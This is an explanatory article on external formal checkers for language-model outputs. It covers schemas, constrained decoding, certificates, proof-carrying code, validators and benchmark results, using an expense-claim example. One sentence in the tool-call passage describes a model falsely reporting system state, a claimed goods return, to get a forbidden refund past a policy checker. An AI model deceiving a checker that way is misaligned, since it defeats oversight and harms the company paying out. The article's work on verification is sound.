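# External formal checkers for the structured outputs of language models

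## What an external formal checker does

An external formal checker is a program that tests a language model's output against fixed rules and accepts or rejects it. Compilers, database constraints and proof assistants (programs that verify mathematical proofs step by step) checked human work this way long before language models existed. A language model generates text one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. This procedure does not guarantee that a program will run, that a proof holds or that a form obeys company policy. A checker can supply part of that guarantee if it can parse the output. How much it can guarantee depends on the rules, who wrote them and the information available to the checker.

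### One expense claim, from policy to verdict

Suppose a company's travel policy lets staff claim up to €40 a day for meals. That sentence is a *requirement*: what the output ought to satisfy, as a person or institution means it, usually in prose. An employee photographs a restaurant bill, and a language model turns the photograph into a record for the accounts system. The model is the *generator*. The record is a *structured output*, meaning output in a form that a program can parse. In JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values, it might look like this:

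```
{"employee": "E-2041", "date": "2026-03-12",
 "category": "meal", "amount": 62.00, "currency": "EUR"}
```

A programmer at the company has written two tests. The first checks that the record has all five fields, a real calendar date and a number in the "amount" field. The second checks that the amount is at most 40 whenever the category is "meal". Together the tests form the *specification*, which is the requirement restated in a formal language that a program can evaluate. The program that evaluates them is the *formal checker*. The record passes the first test but fails the second, so the checker rejects it.

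If the model had written "sixty-two" under "amount", it would have made a *structural error*, which is one that breaks the declared form, such as a missing field or a broken link. The €62 dinner is a *substantive error*. The record is well formed, so a checker that tests only form would have accepted it, but it violates the requirement. False or unsuitable outputs are also substantive errors.

Now suppose the employee submits two bills of €31 for the same day. Each record passes both tests, but the day's total is €62, which exceeds the policy's daily cap. The records have *conformance* because they satisfy the specification. The specification lacks *fidelity*, meaning that it does not match the requirement, because the programmer capped each claim instead of each day. The result is a *false acceptance*, in which the checker passes an output that violates the requirement. The same mistake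 causes a *false rejection* when a single €62 hotel bill covers two days of meals, because the policy allows the claim but the checker refuses it.

Soundness and completeness are properties of the checking program, measured against the specification alone. A *sound* checker accepts only outputs that conform, and a *complete* checker accepts every output that conforms. A bug in the program can break both properties without any change to the specification. For example, a checker might compare amounts with a €40 limit as text, character by character, instead of as numbers. It would then accept a €100 lunch, because "100.00" sorts before "40.00", and refuse a €9 sandwich, because "9.00" sorts after "40.00".

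A false acceptance therefore means either that the checker passed an output that does not conform to the specification, or that the output conforms but the specification is unfaithful to the actual requirements. Debugging the checker fixes only the first problem. For example, if the model misreads a €26 bill as €36, the record still passes both tests, and a sound checker will accept it every time. The company surely requires correct amounts, but its specification omits that requirement, and the checker could not test it anyway without the bill or a card statement for comparison.

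These tests do *normative checking*, which means checking whether an output meets a standard of correctness or permissibility. Producing the output is a separate and often harder task.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires making sure that no digit repeats within any of its 27 groups of nine. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses Sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve. Factorisation is similar. Finding that 8,633 is 89 × 97 requires a search through possible divisors, but one multiplication confirms it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives less obvious examples. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the computation can produce a certificate that anyone can verify quickly. Some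 optimisation problems also produce a certificate that a solution is the best possible, so a phone could check a solution found by a powerful machine.

One limit on this advantage is that claims of absence can be hard to check. A solution proves its own existence, as Cook points out, but someone who reports that no solution exists has to show that the search missed nothing. A certificate of infeasibility can show this, but one is not always available. Wei's other example, a website like Instagram that takes years to build and little time to test, looks weaker for the same reason. A visitor can quickly see whether photographs load, but clicking around cannot establish that no sequence of requests would expose another user's private messages, because that claim covers every possible sequence.

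McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that if a program returns one of finitely many answers and nothing else, a checker can't test that answer faster than a program could compute it. If it could, one could submit every possible answer in turn and keep the one the checker accepts. This would compute the answer faster than any program can, which is a contradiction. For checking to be faster than computing, the answer has to come with extra information, which they call a *witness* or *certificate*.

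One example is a program that decides whether the nodes of a graph, a set of points joined by edges, can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. A plain yes or no gives the user little to check. If the answer is yes, the program can also output the colouring, and the checker looks at each edge. If the answer is no, the program can output a closed loop with an odd number of edges. Colours must alternate around any loop, which is impossible when the number of edges is odd. The user needs to understand why such a loop rules out a colouring, but not why every uncolourable graph contains one, which matters only for designing the program.

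Theory also limits which problems have witnesses guaranteed to be small and quick to check. McConnell and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no problem always has witnesses whose size and checking time are bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, then the problem lies in NP ∩ coNP, the class in which both yes and no answers have short proofs. Most complexity theorists believe that many scheduling and routing problems fall outside this class. McConnell and colleagues see no reason to restrict certification to it, since witnesses without a polynomial bound have confirmed optimal solutions to such problems in practice.

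Checking a string is sometimes harder than generating one. Peyrichou (2026) observes in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, a survey of formal language theory, that producing some valid string from a grammar is trivial, since it only requires applying the rules until nothing is left to expand. Deciding whether a given string is valid gets harder as the grammar grows more expressive, from linear time for the simplest grammars to undecidable for unrestricted ones. Generation becomes hard only under constraints, such as a target meaning, and then it can be as hard as parsing or harder. Peyrichou attributes the asymmetry to the fact that a recogniser must handle any string it is given, while a generator may be able to choose which string to produce. The output format chosen for a language model therefore largely determines how much computation checking takes, and a restrictive format makes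 checking faster but limits what the output can express.

A formal checker needs a problem that is specified exactly enough to check. McConnell and colleagues found that writing checkers exposed hidden assumptions in their own specifications. For example, an early routine for splitting a graph into robustly connected parts worked only if the graph had no isolated nodes, a condition nobody had written down. An expense policy that allows "reasonable" costs is much less exact than the graph problem.

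### Certificates and proof-carrying code

The idea of trusting a small checker instead of a large producer has a fairly continuous history from the 1970s. Robin Milner developed a proof-checking program called LCF at Stanford in 1972. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts that in LCF's successor at Edinburgh, Milner made theorems a protected data type, so that the only way to obtain one was to apply inference rules to axioms. The University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* describes the resulting architecture, in which elaborate search procedures may look for a proof in any way, but a small trusted *kernel* must check every basic inference.

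A bug brought certificates into everyday software. In 1989 Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began LEDA, a library of graph and geometry algorithms. Its early test for planarity (whether a graph can be drawn on paper without crossing edges) wrongly declared some planar graphs non-planar. The algorithm was correct and well known, and McConnell and colleagues note that this was partly why users believed the program. The repaired version returns evidence for its answer. For a planar graph, it gives the order of the edges around each node. The checker uses this order to count the faces *f* of the drawing and, for a connected graph with *n* nodes and *m* edges, tests Euler's relation *n* + *f* = *m* + 2. For a non-planar graph, it identifies a copy of one of two small non-planar graphs, possibly with extra nodes along the edges. The planarity module has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. The module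 that finds maximum matchings has 280 lines and its checker has 26.

Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, state the general scheme. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output and *w* the witness. Let φ(*x*) mean that the input is legitimate, ψ(*x*, *y*) that the output is right for it, and *W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) that the witness passes inspection. The scheme needs

φ(*x*) ∧ *W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) → ψ(*x*, *y*),

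and it also needs a checker that really does compute *W*. The first is a piece of mathematics, and the second is a fact about a program. For years the usual answer to doubts about the program, as *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) recalls, was that checkers are simple and one may assume they are right.

An attempt at formal verification exposed a gap in LEDA's 26-line checker for maximum matchings. A matching is a set of edges no two of which share a node, and the checker was meant to confirm that a proposed matching was as large as possible. It computed an upper bound from the witness and compared it with the length of the proposed list, but never tested whether the listed edges belonged to the graph. Abdulaziz and colleagues write that its developers had apparently taken this for granted, and that the gap was found only when researchers tried to verify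 the program. The gap may never have mattered when LEDA's own code produced the matchings, but the checker would not have detected edges invented by a language model.

McConnell and colleagues also warn that a checker for a sorting program will pass a sorted list with half the items missing if it tests only whether the list is in order. The checker needs the original input, in a copy that the producer cannot alter. In the expense example, it needs the bill itself, because the model's record of the bill may be wrong.

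*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes *proof-carrying code*, a scheme in which an operating system runs an untrusted user's code inside its own core only if the code comes with a certificate, a proof that it is safe. The proof is required because a stray write to memory there can do real damage. The system publishes a safety policy, which includes a procedure for converting any submitted program into a logical formula. A proof of that formula establishes that the program never touches forbidden memory. The untrusted producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The system then derives the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it. Tampering with the code changes the formula, so the old proof fails unless the altered code is still safe.

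They tried this on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no human help. Checking one took 1 to 3 milliseconds, using a proof checker about five pages long in C. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* states that the receiver still has to trust that the validator is implemented correctly and that the receiver's own safety policy is sound. These make up the *trusted base*, everything that must be correct for the verdict to be reliable. The producer is not in it, so the scheme would work just as well if the producer were a language model.

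The packet filters also show how narrow a proved property can be. The policy placed no condition on a filter's final result, so a filter that threw away every message could have carried a valid proof even though it would have been useless to its owner.

### Pareschi's proposal: production and appropriate use

*From Dependency to Compositionality* (Pareschi, 2026) applies this division of labour to language models in general. The model produces the output, and a separate typed analyser supplies what Pareschi calls "knowledge of appropriate use". This knowledge consists of grammar and facts about the world when the output is English, and of a type system and security practice when it is program code. The scheme does not require retraining the model or looking inside it.

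The analyser is based on Combinatory Categorial Grammar, a theory in which every word has a partial logical meaning and a type that determines what it can combine with. "John loves" has the type S/NP, a sentence missing a noun phrase on its right, and the meaning λ*y*. love(john, *y*), where *y* stands for the person loved, who is not yet specified. Because every beginning of a sentence gets a type and a partial meaning, the analyser can process a model's text from left to right. Pareschi calls converting text into these typed formulas "lifting".

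Checking has a compositional layer, which catches parts that do not fit together, such as a missing argument or a mismatched type, and a content layer, which compares the lifted formula with an outside source. Pareschi's example for the content layer is the sentence "The Aztec god Zeus loved Europa", which is grammatical. After the sentence's fourth word, the formula already contains the claim aztec(zeus). A lookup in a reference source returns "Greek", so the system can flag the claim before the verb arrives. Pareschi also analyses a mistake by a commercial model, which named Elijah as the brother of the biblical Esau when the brother was Jacob. There the formula contains a description, "the brother of Esau", and the lookup has to find whom it describes. The check should fire only where the text asserts a claim, not where it denies one or reports someone else's. The formula preserves this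 distinction.

For program code, Pareschi works through an example in Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. The original function changes a minimum deposit. Only the contract's owner can call it, and it rejects amounts that are too small and logs the change. A model's version, taken from an earlier benchmark, keeps the owner check but omits the amount check and the log entry. Pareschi writes a type for each version by hand, listing its conditions and effects. Comparing the types shows, without running the code, that the model's version lacks two items.

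The comparison works because the expected type already contained the missing obligations, which someone had to take from a written description or a reference implementation. Pareschi classifies the omission as a compositional failure. By the definitions above, it began as a substantive error in well-formed code and became a type mismatch once a person had written the norm into the specification. The border between form and substance can therefore move, provided someone does that work.

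The move does not work well for some errors. In 2016, attackers drained roughly a third of the holdings of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Its contract made an outside call before updating its own records, which let the attackers re-enter the contract and withdraw against the old balance. Such code contains no type errors. Pareschi suggests at one point that a checker could flag the fault as soon as the outside call appears, but later concedes that the call alone does not reveal it. The concession seems right, because a left-to-right analyser that has only reached the call cannot tell whether an update will follow.

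None of this has been implemented. Pareschi presents the Solidity types as a hypothesis and only sketches the tighter version, in which the analyser steers the model as it writes. The paper's limitations include the lack of a complete pipeline, even for a passage of several paragraphs. The paper analyses no dataset. It cites a benchmark in which 20–26% of the contracts generated without retrieval were functionally correct, but the models tested, such as ChatGPT-4o and CodeLlama, have long been overtaken by newer systems. That figure supports the need for checking but is not evidence of whether this checker would work.

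The design leaves a future implementation to specify how a lifted formula becomes a database query and which sources to trust. The parsers that Pareschi relies on use a neural network to assign types to words, and another network is planned for Solidity. Such a network would be part of the trusted base, so a wrong type could make the verdict wrong even if every later step followed fixed rules.

The proposal is best read as a clear statement of an architecture, and it leaves three questions open. The first is whether generating and judging can be separated when a model may draft the rules as well as the output. The second is whether the separation requires a different program, a different author for the specification, or a different source of facts. The third is whether formal checks can find substantive errors, such as the misread restaurant bill, or only errors that somebody foresaw and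 wrote down.

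## Checking structure with schemas, grammars and graph rules

Structural errors are the easiest to define exactly, because the declared form settles what counts as an error. For JSON, the usual language for declaring it is JSON Schema, a standard in which a schema lists an object's fields and the type and permitted values of each. A schema for the expense record might look like this:

```
{"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false,
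 "required": ["employee", "date", "category", "amount", "currency"],
 "properties": {
   "employee": {"type": "string"},
   "date": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
   "category": {"enum": ["meal", "hotel", "transport", "other"]},
   "amount": {"type": "number"},
   "currency": {"enum": ["EUR"]}}}
```

A program can apply these rules while the model is writing, by blocking any text that would break them (*constrained decoding*), or it can test the finished record (*validation*).

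### Masking tokens during generation

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the scores before this conversion. The decoder works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar and, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes, sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so that its probability becomes zero. The sampler then picks from the remaining tokens, and the decoder updates its position in the grammar.

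Suppose the model has just written the field name "amount" and gives 60% probability to the token "62", 10% to "26", 20% to a quotation mark and 10% to a euro sign. The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the last two. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token *s* as

P_C(*s*) = P(*s*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, here 70%. The probability of "62" rises to 86% and that of "26" to 14%. The model can no longer write "sixty-two", which would have to start with a quotation mark. But the right number is still only six times as likely as the misreading, exactly as before, because the mask divides both by the same *Z*.

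The rules determine how the decoder keeps track of its position. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, can handle types, closed lists and simple patterns. Nested objects need a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for expanding symbols regardless of what surrounds them. *XGrammar* (2024) runs such a grammar with a stack that records which structures are still open. The stack can grow without limit, so no decoder can prepare every mask in advance. XGrammar therefore precomputes which tokens are always valid or always invalid at each point in the grammar, and during generation it checks only the tokens whose validity depends on the stack.

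The extra work can be small. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured 4 to 8 milliseconds for XGrammar to prepare a schema, while the older decoder Outlines averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the model. Masking can also save time. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains that when the grammar allows only one token, the decoder can write it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) reports that constrained decoding can speed up generation by 50%.

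### What a grammar cannot express

A validator parses the finished record, tests each rule and returns a list of violations, so it needs no masks. If the record fails, the time spent generating it is lost and the model has to generate another. But the validator can read any part of the record in any order, which many structural rules require.

Suppose an expense report contains a list of receipts, and each claim names the receipt that supports it. A context-free grammar can require the claim to contain an identifier, but it cannot in general require that identifier to appear in the list. A parser for such a grammar keeps its memory on a stack, so it can reach an older name only by discarding everything above it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the same problem in program code, where a reference to a memory buffer must name a buffer that the program has already declared. The paper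 proposes a mask that changes with the text written so far, which rules out undeclared names but leaves the program's meaning to external checks.

JSON Schema itself contains rules of this kind. One forbids duplicate items in a list, and another makes the requirements on one field depend on another field's value. The company .txt, which sells a constrained decoder, wrote on the official JSON Schema site (2025) that it was still working on these features and that no other product supported them during generation.

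In an argument graph, the nodes are statements and the edges run from reasons to the conclusions they support. If A supports B, B supports C and C supports A, the argument is circular, even though every edge is well formed. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, point out that grammar-constrained decoding cannot express the rule that a graph must have no cycles. A short program can check this. It repeatedly deletes every node that has no incoming edge, along with the edges leaving it, until no such node is left. If any nodes remain, they contain a cycle. The program removes each edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

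A different output format can sometimes make the test for cycles unnecessary. If each conclusion contains its reasons as nested objects, the model cannot write a cycle, and an ordinary JSON grammar is enough, but a reason that supports two conclusions has to appear twice. The format can also exclude cycles by letting each new node refer only to nodes already declared. A mask of the kind in *Decode-Time Grammars* could enforce this rule, but the model would have to write each node after the ones it refers to.

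### Coverage on 9,558 real schemas

In 2025, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, compared masking with validation on 9,558 real schemas from JSONSchemaBench. They measured *coverage*, the share of schemas for which a system produced an output that passed validation. Popular constrained decoders covered as little as 50%. A loop that validated each output and sent the errors back to the model reached 95%, typically at a cost of one to three extra seconds per schema. Their results for two commercial models show where the gain came from:

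| | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's constrained decoding | 50.2% (1.7 s) | 77.9% (1.9 s) |
| First attempt without constraints | 86% | 91% |
| Up to 5 retries, starting afresh each time | 94% (4.1 s) | 97% (3.2 s) |
| Up to 5 retries, with errors as feedback | 94% (3.6 s) | 98% (3.1 s) |

Most of the improvement came before any feedback. GPT-5 nano gained about 36 points from writing without the constrained decoder, and only 8 from retries. Feedback helped on the hardest group of schemas, where that model scored 92.1% with error messages and 86.6% with blind retries. Constrained decoding scored 9.5% on the same group.

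Some of the decoders' failures come from the theoretical limit on what grammars can express, and others from engineering. A model's tokens may not line up with the grammar's symbols, complex patterns can produce enormous automata, and some libraries don't fully support even the features that a context-free grammar can express. The researchers also say that such grammars can't express numerical limits, which seems too strong because a bounded range of integers is a finite set that a grammar can list. The decoder used by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, kept answers between 0 and 999.

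The guarantee does hold on simpler schemas. Chavan wrote 14 tasks for five small models, whose outputs were valid 79% to 100% of the time without constraints. With either constrained decoder, every model's outputs were valid 100% of the time. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) likewise found that a grammar built from the specific schema outperformed a general JSON grammar, which outperformed no constraint. However, the paper had to replace six schemas with equivalents its converter could handle, and it enforced only the general grammar for five more.

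The 95% figure may not hold for languages other than JSON, which is abundant in training data. Lee and colleagues suggest that masking may remain useful for unfamiliar languages or where a retry would take too long. Their benchmark also counts every schema equally, although real traffic may consist mostly of simple ones. Validators are also imperfect. *Blaze* (2025) counts only twelve implementations with a perfect score on the official tests for the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, and its developers found bugs in other validators that those tests miss.

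### SysML v2: a grammar against a full conformance tool

SysML v2 is a textual language in which engineers describe systems such as vehicles and medical devices. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) gave 151 descriptions to each of four language models, which produced 604 first drafts. They ran every draft through a grammar parser and SysIDE, a production tool that also resolves names and checks types and ownership.

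The parser accepted 369 drafts, and SysIDE accepted 309 of those and no others. SysIDE rejected the remaining 60, so about 16% of the grammatical drafts were unusable. This may understate how often a grammar check misses errors, because some of the 235 drafts that failed both checks could have contained unresolved names as well as bad syntax.

One of their examples defines a wheel. It gives the tyre a width, then calculates the wheel's outer diameter as the hub diameter plus twice the tyre's height. The grammar accepts this, but SysIDE reports that no feature called "height" exists. A model could fix the error by adding a height. It could also replace "height" with "width", which is declared as the same kind of quantity. The name and type checks would then pass, but the diameter would be wrong.

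LaVoie and colleagues returned SysIDE's errors to the models until each draft passed. All 604 eventually did, 94% of them within two repairs. The researchers did not test whether the accepted drafts described the intended systems, so the 100% pass rate shows only that the drafts satisfied SysIDE's checks.

### The argument-graph experiment

Bąba and Chudziak tested whether a second language model should review structure. They took complete argument graphs that human annotators had drawn for 112 short texts and converted them into records with 576 statements and 385 arguments in total. Each graph had three to ten nodes. Because the annotations supplied the correct structure, any structural objection to an unaltered graph was a mistake.

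They then made damaged copies, each with a single defect: a missing required field, a duplicated identifier, a link to a node that did not exist, or a cycle of support. A deterministic validator checked the schema, followed the links and confirmed that each statement appeared word for word in the source text. They discarded one copy in which the validator found an unintended kind of defect, which left 404 damaged graphs. The model reviewer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, set to almost no randomness, with a prompt based on the reviewer role in an earlier system. It examined each damaged and undamaged graph three times, for 1,548 calls in all.

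| Defect | Graphs | Reviewer found it in at least one run | Reviewer found it in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a missing node | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Cycle of support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The validator found all 404 defects, which was guaranteed because its rules covered exactly these four classes. The result therefore doesn't measure how well it detects other kinds of defects. The more informative result is that the reviewer did almost as well, even on cycles, which require following a chain of links. Larger graphs might be harder for the reviewer, and Bąba and Chudziak cite other work in which models' reasoning got worse as graphs grew.

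The two checkers differed more on the undamaged graphs. The validator accepted all 112, while the reviewer wrongly objected to 11. The reviewer's verdict changed between identical calls on 6.2% of the undamaged graphs. It made more mistakes on graphs containing an exception, a premise that blocks an argument if accepted, because it sometimes treated the exception as support. A review took a median of 2.8 seconds and a validation about one millisecond. If such a reviewer controls a repair loop, it will send back about one in ten sound graphs for unnecessary changes.

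A final test concerned each argument's *scheme*, a label for its pattern of reasoning, such as an appeal to expert opinion. The schema declared closed lists of values for statement type, proof standard and whether an argument is for or against, but it allowed any text for the scheme, with an informal instruction to use the taxonomy of the philosopher Douglas Walton. Gemini filled in all four fields for 112 texts and never used a value outside the closed lists. However, it gave 27 arguments in 24 graphs scheme labels from outside the taxonomy, including one that named a type of attack from a different theory. Another 32 labels were variant spellings of real schemes.

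Bąba and Chudziak conclude that neither checker could have caught the wrong labels, because the validator had no list to compare them with and the reviewer had no criterion. This is clearly right for the validator but less certain for the reviewer, since they describe only the validator's run on these graphs. In the main experiment, where a program had assigned schemes mechanically, 218 of the reviewer's 261 raw objections concerned schemes. The researchers judged these objections largely correct and therefore left them out of the error count. A model reviewer can evidently detect some unsuitable labels without a list, though less consistently than a validator with one. Once someone declares the list, the validator can reject every label outside it, but it still cannot check whether a permitted label suits the argument.

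### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often well-formed records contain the right values. They gave 21 models a source, a question and a JSON schema, and compared every value in the answer with a human-written reference. The sources were 5,000 text records, 209 scanned documents and 115 recorded meetings, all supplied as text so that the scores do not depend on a model's ability to process images or audio.

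The best model got 83.0% of values right on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. On text, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON that fitted the schema more than 99% of the time, but only 48.6% of its records were correct in every field. In one meeting, the speakers described a target market aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35", which would pass any schema that only requires text in that field.

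Exact matching makes these scores somewhat harsh. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and a correct list in a different order loses marks. The best audio model still reached only 46.4% on a softer score that gives credit for shared words. Singh and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so current systems may do better. Singh and colleagues work for a vendor whose model appears in the ranking, though not at the top.

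*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measures this kind of failure with the *wrong-valid-schema rate*, the share of all outputs that fit the schema but fail the task. Ray tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic, logic and similar problems. When only the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 49.5% were valid but wrong. With a schema enforced during decoding, all were valid and 88.9% were valid but wrong. The share of outputs that software could both read and use correctly hardly changed, falling from 12.0% to 11.0%. Enforcing the schema mainly replaced failures that a parser would have caught with wrong answers that it would accept.

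A stricter schema can catch some of these errors, but not all. In one of Chavan's tasks, the model had to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model wrote only the search call, with or without a mask, and the output was valid because the schema required only one call. Requiring at least two would have exposed the omission, but it would not have caught the error of another small model, which wrote both calls but filled the email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

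### Do constraints themselves reduce correctness?

Ray's accuracy figures suggest that a mask can cause errors as well as hide them. Answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0% in the main test. In a calendar task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced 200 valid meeting requests under each method, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as a valid entry for 180 minutes when the request was for a 30-minute meeting.

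Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask cannot lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning must stay the same, and the constraint must allow the correct answer. The argument extends the formula above to a whole answer. Let *Z\** be the product of the allowed probabilities at each step along the correct answer *Y\**. Then

P_C(*Y\**) = P(*Y\**) / *Z\**,

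and since *Z\** is at most 1, the probability of the correct answer stays the same or rises. In experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were equal. Constraints that carried information about the answer helped most. For a puzzle that joins the last letters of four words, for example, they allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Such constraints gained up to 17.4%.

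Much of the loss that earlier studies blamed on masking seems to come from asking for a format at all. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects in six open-weight models. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. When the open-weight models answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two.

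Something other than the removal of invalid tokens must explain the calendar result. Every unmasked request was already valid, so those tokens can have had very little probability, and removing them should have changed almost nothing. The decoder may have accepted only some of the valid ways to write the object, for example by requiring a fixed order of fields or particular spacing. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* calls a decoder without this fault *minimally invasive*, meaning that every valid output the model could write remains available. Two other findings support this explanation. Ray found that one model's accuracy depended on which serving software applied the schema. *STAGE* (2026) reports that adding a grammar to a model already trained for the task lowered schema validity by four points, which should not happen with a mask that matches the schema exactly.

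The proof also assumes the reasoning is fixed, so it does not cover a schema that leaves no room for reasoning. In a smaller test by Ray, accuracy was 26.8% with a schema that had only an answer field, 36.5% with an added rationale field, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before formatting the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines solving and formatting in a single pass by switching the mask on after the reasoning, which adds 5 to 20 tokens.

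The remaining condition, that the constraint must allow the correct answer, is easy to break by accident. Suppose the company adds its €40 limit to the mask for the "amount" field. The mask then forbids the token "62", leaving only "26" from the model's original candidates, so a €62 dinner enters the accounts as a valid claim for €26. Without the limit in the mask, the model would probably have written the true amount, and a validator would have rejected the claim.

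The evidence supports testing each combination of model, schema and decoder with and without a mask on the same prompt, especially for small models, but it does not show that masking makes models less accurate in general.

### Listing the requirements and placing each check

1. List every field, its type and its permitted values, then every link between parts of the output, then any property of the whole, such as the absence of cycles. Look closely at fields that accept free text. If a closed list of values exists, declare it.

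2. For each requirement, note how much of the output a program must see to test it. A requirement on a single field usually suits a mask. One that compares distant parts usually needs a validator, unless a different format would make the error impossible to write.

3. Ask what a violation would reveal. A missing bracket is a slip in writing, and a mask can safely prevent it. An amount above the limit may be an accurate record of a real bill, so the check should come afterwards. A masked list of values needs an entry such as "other", or the model will have to pick a false one when none fits.

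4. Let the model finish any reasoning before the mask begins.

5. Validate every finished output against the full schema, even if a mask has already enforced part of it, because the decoder may support only some of the rules.

6. Test the validator with correct outputs and with copies that each contain one deliberate defect. It should accept the former, reject the latter and report where each defect lies.

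For an expense report with several claims, receipts and approvals, the result might be:

| Requirement | What the program must see | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is a number | One field | Mask, then validator |
| The category is on the company's list | One field | Mask with an "other" option, then validator |
| The date exists in the calendar | One field | Validator, since the pattern in the schema accepts 31 February |
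| Each claim names a listed receipt | The claim and the receipt list | Validator |
| No chain of approvals leads back to its start | Every approval link | Graph test |
| Meals total at most €40 a day | All meal claims for that day | Validator only |

Bąba and Chudziak propose running such exact checks on every output and sending only the questions those checks cannot settle to a model reviewer, and finally to a person.

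## Giving the checker knowledge of the subject

A checker can detect a substantive error only if it has both the rule the output breaks and the facts that show the breach.

### One hotel claim at four levels

Suppose the company in the expense example also pays for hotels, up to €150 a night in Lyon and €200 in Paris. An employee spends three nights in Lyon at €140 a night. The correct record of the bill is:

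```
{"employee": "E-2041", "category": "hotel", "city": "Lyon",
 "check_in": "2026-03-09", "check_out": "2026-03-12",
 "nights": 3, "rate": 140.00, "amount": 420.00,
 "purpose": "client visit"}
```

The company can test such a record at four levels. A schema fixes the fields and their types. Cross-field rules require the number of nights to match the dates and the amount to equal the nights times the rate. Domain rules apply the company's limit for each city. Finally, the checker compares the amount with the employee's card statement, which comes from the bank rather than the model.

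| Faulty claim | Level that catches it | Why earlier levels miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes "three" for the nights | Schema | |
| The model writes 4 nights and €560 | Rules across fields | Both values are numbers |
| The employee chose a room at €190, and the model records it correctly | Domain rules | The dates and the sum agree |
| The model misreads €140 as €104 and writes a total of €312 | Card statement | The sum agrees and the rate is under the limit |
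| The employee was on holiday | None | The employee did stay at the hotel and pay €420 |

The checker flags the €190 room as over the Lyon limit only because the record names the right city. If the model had wrongly written "Paris", the checker would have applied the Paris limit and passed the rate, and the total would still have matched the card statement.

The holiday passes because none of the four levels contains information about why the employee travelled. A fifth comparison, with the client's visitor log, would expose a trip with no visit, but not a one-hour visit used to justify three nights away. Comparisons with records can also cause false rejections. If the hotel charged €45 for breakfasts to the same card, the statement shows €465, and a checker that requires equal amounts rejects a correct claim for the room.

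Some rules have no matching record. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in workplace policies written by language models. In its restaurant example, a model asked for an attendance rule may write one that relies on staff testimony, although the restaurant stores only check-in records. The rule reads well, but nobody can enforce it from the data. The paper's system chooses a rule's scope, trigger, norm, evidence and procedure, then checks these against the existing logs before writing the rule. It raised the average score on a rubric graded by another model from 68.8% to 81.0%.

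The same requirement applies when a model acts through software tools, for example by issuing a refund. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed tool call against a reviewed policy, earlier calls and a trusted record of the system's state. Its guarantees hold only relative to the formal policy and those trusted inputs. If the model could supply the state itself, it could get a forbidden refund approved by falsely reporting that the customer had returned the goods.

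### Plans

For a plan, the checker's knowledge is an *action model*, which lists the preconditions and effects of every possible action. Researchers usually write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and validators such as VAL check plans against it. The validator starts with a list of the facts that are true before the first step. For each step, it looks up the action's preconditions in the list, rejects the plan if any is missing, and otherwise adds and deletes facts according to the action's effects. After the last step, it checks whether the goal is in the list.

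Suppose a robot in a hall must fetch a parcel from a locked storeroom, and the key is in the hall. A language model proposes that the robot unlock the door, enter and pick up the parcel. The robot must be holding the key to unlock the door. That condition is not in the list of facts, so the validator rejects the first step and reports the missing condition. The model then adds a step to take the key, and the plan passes.

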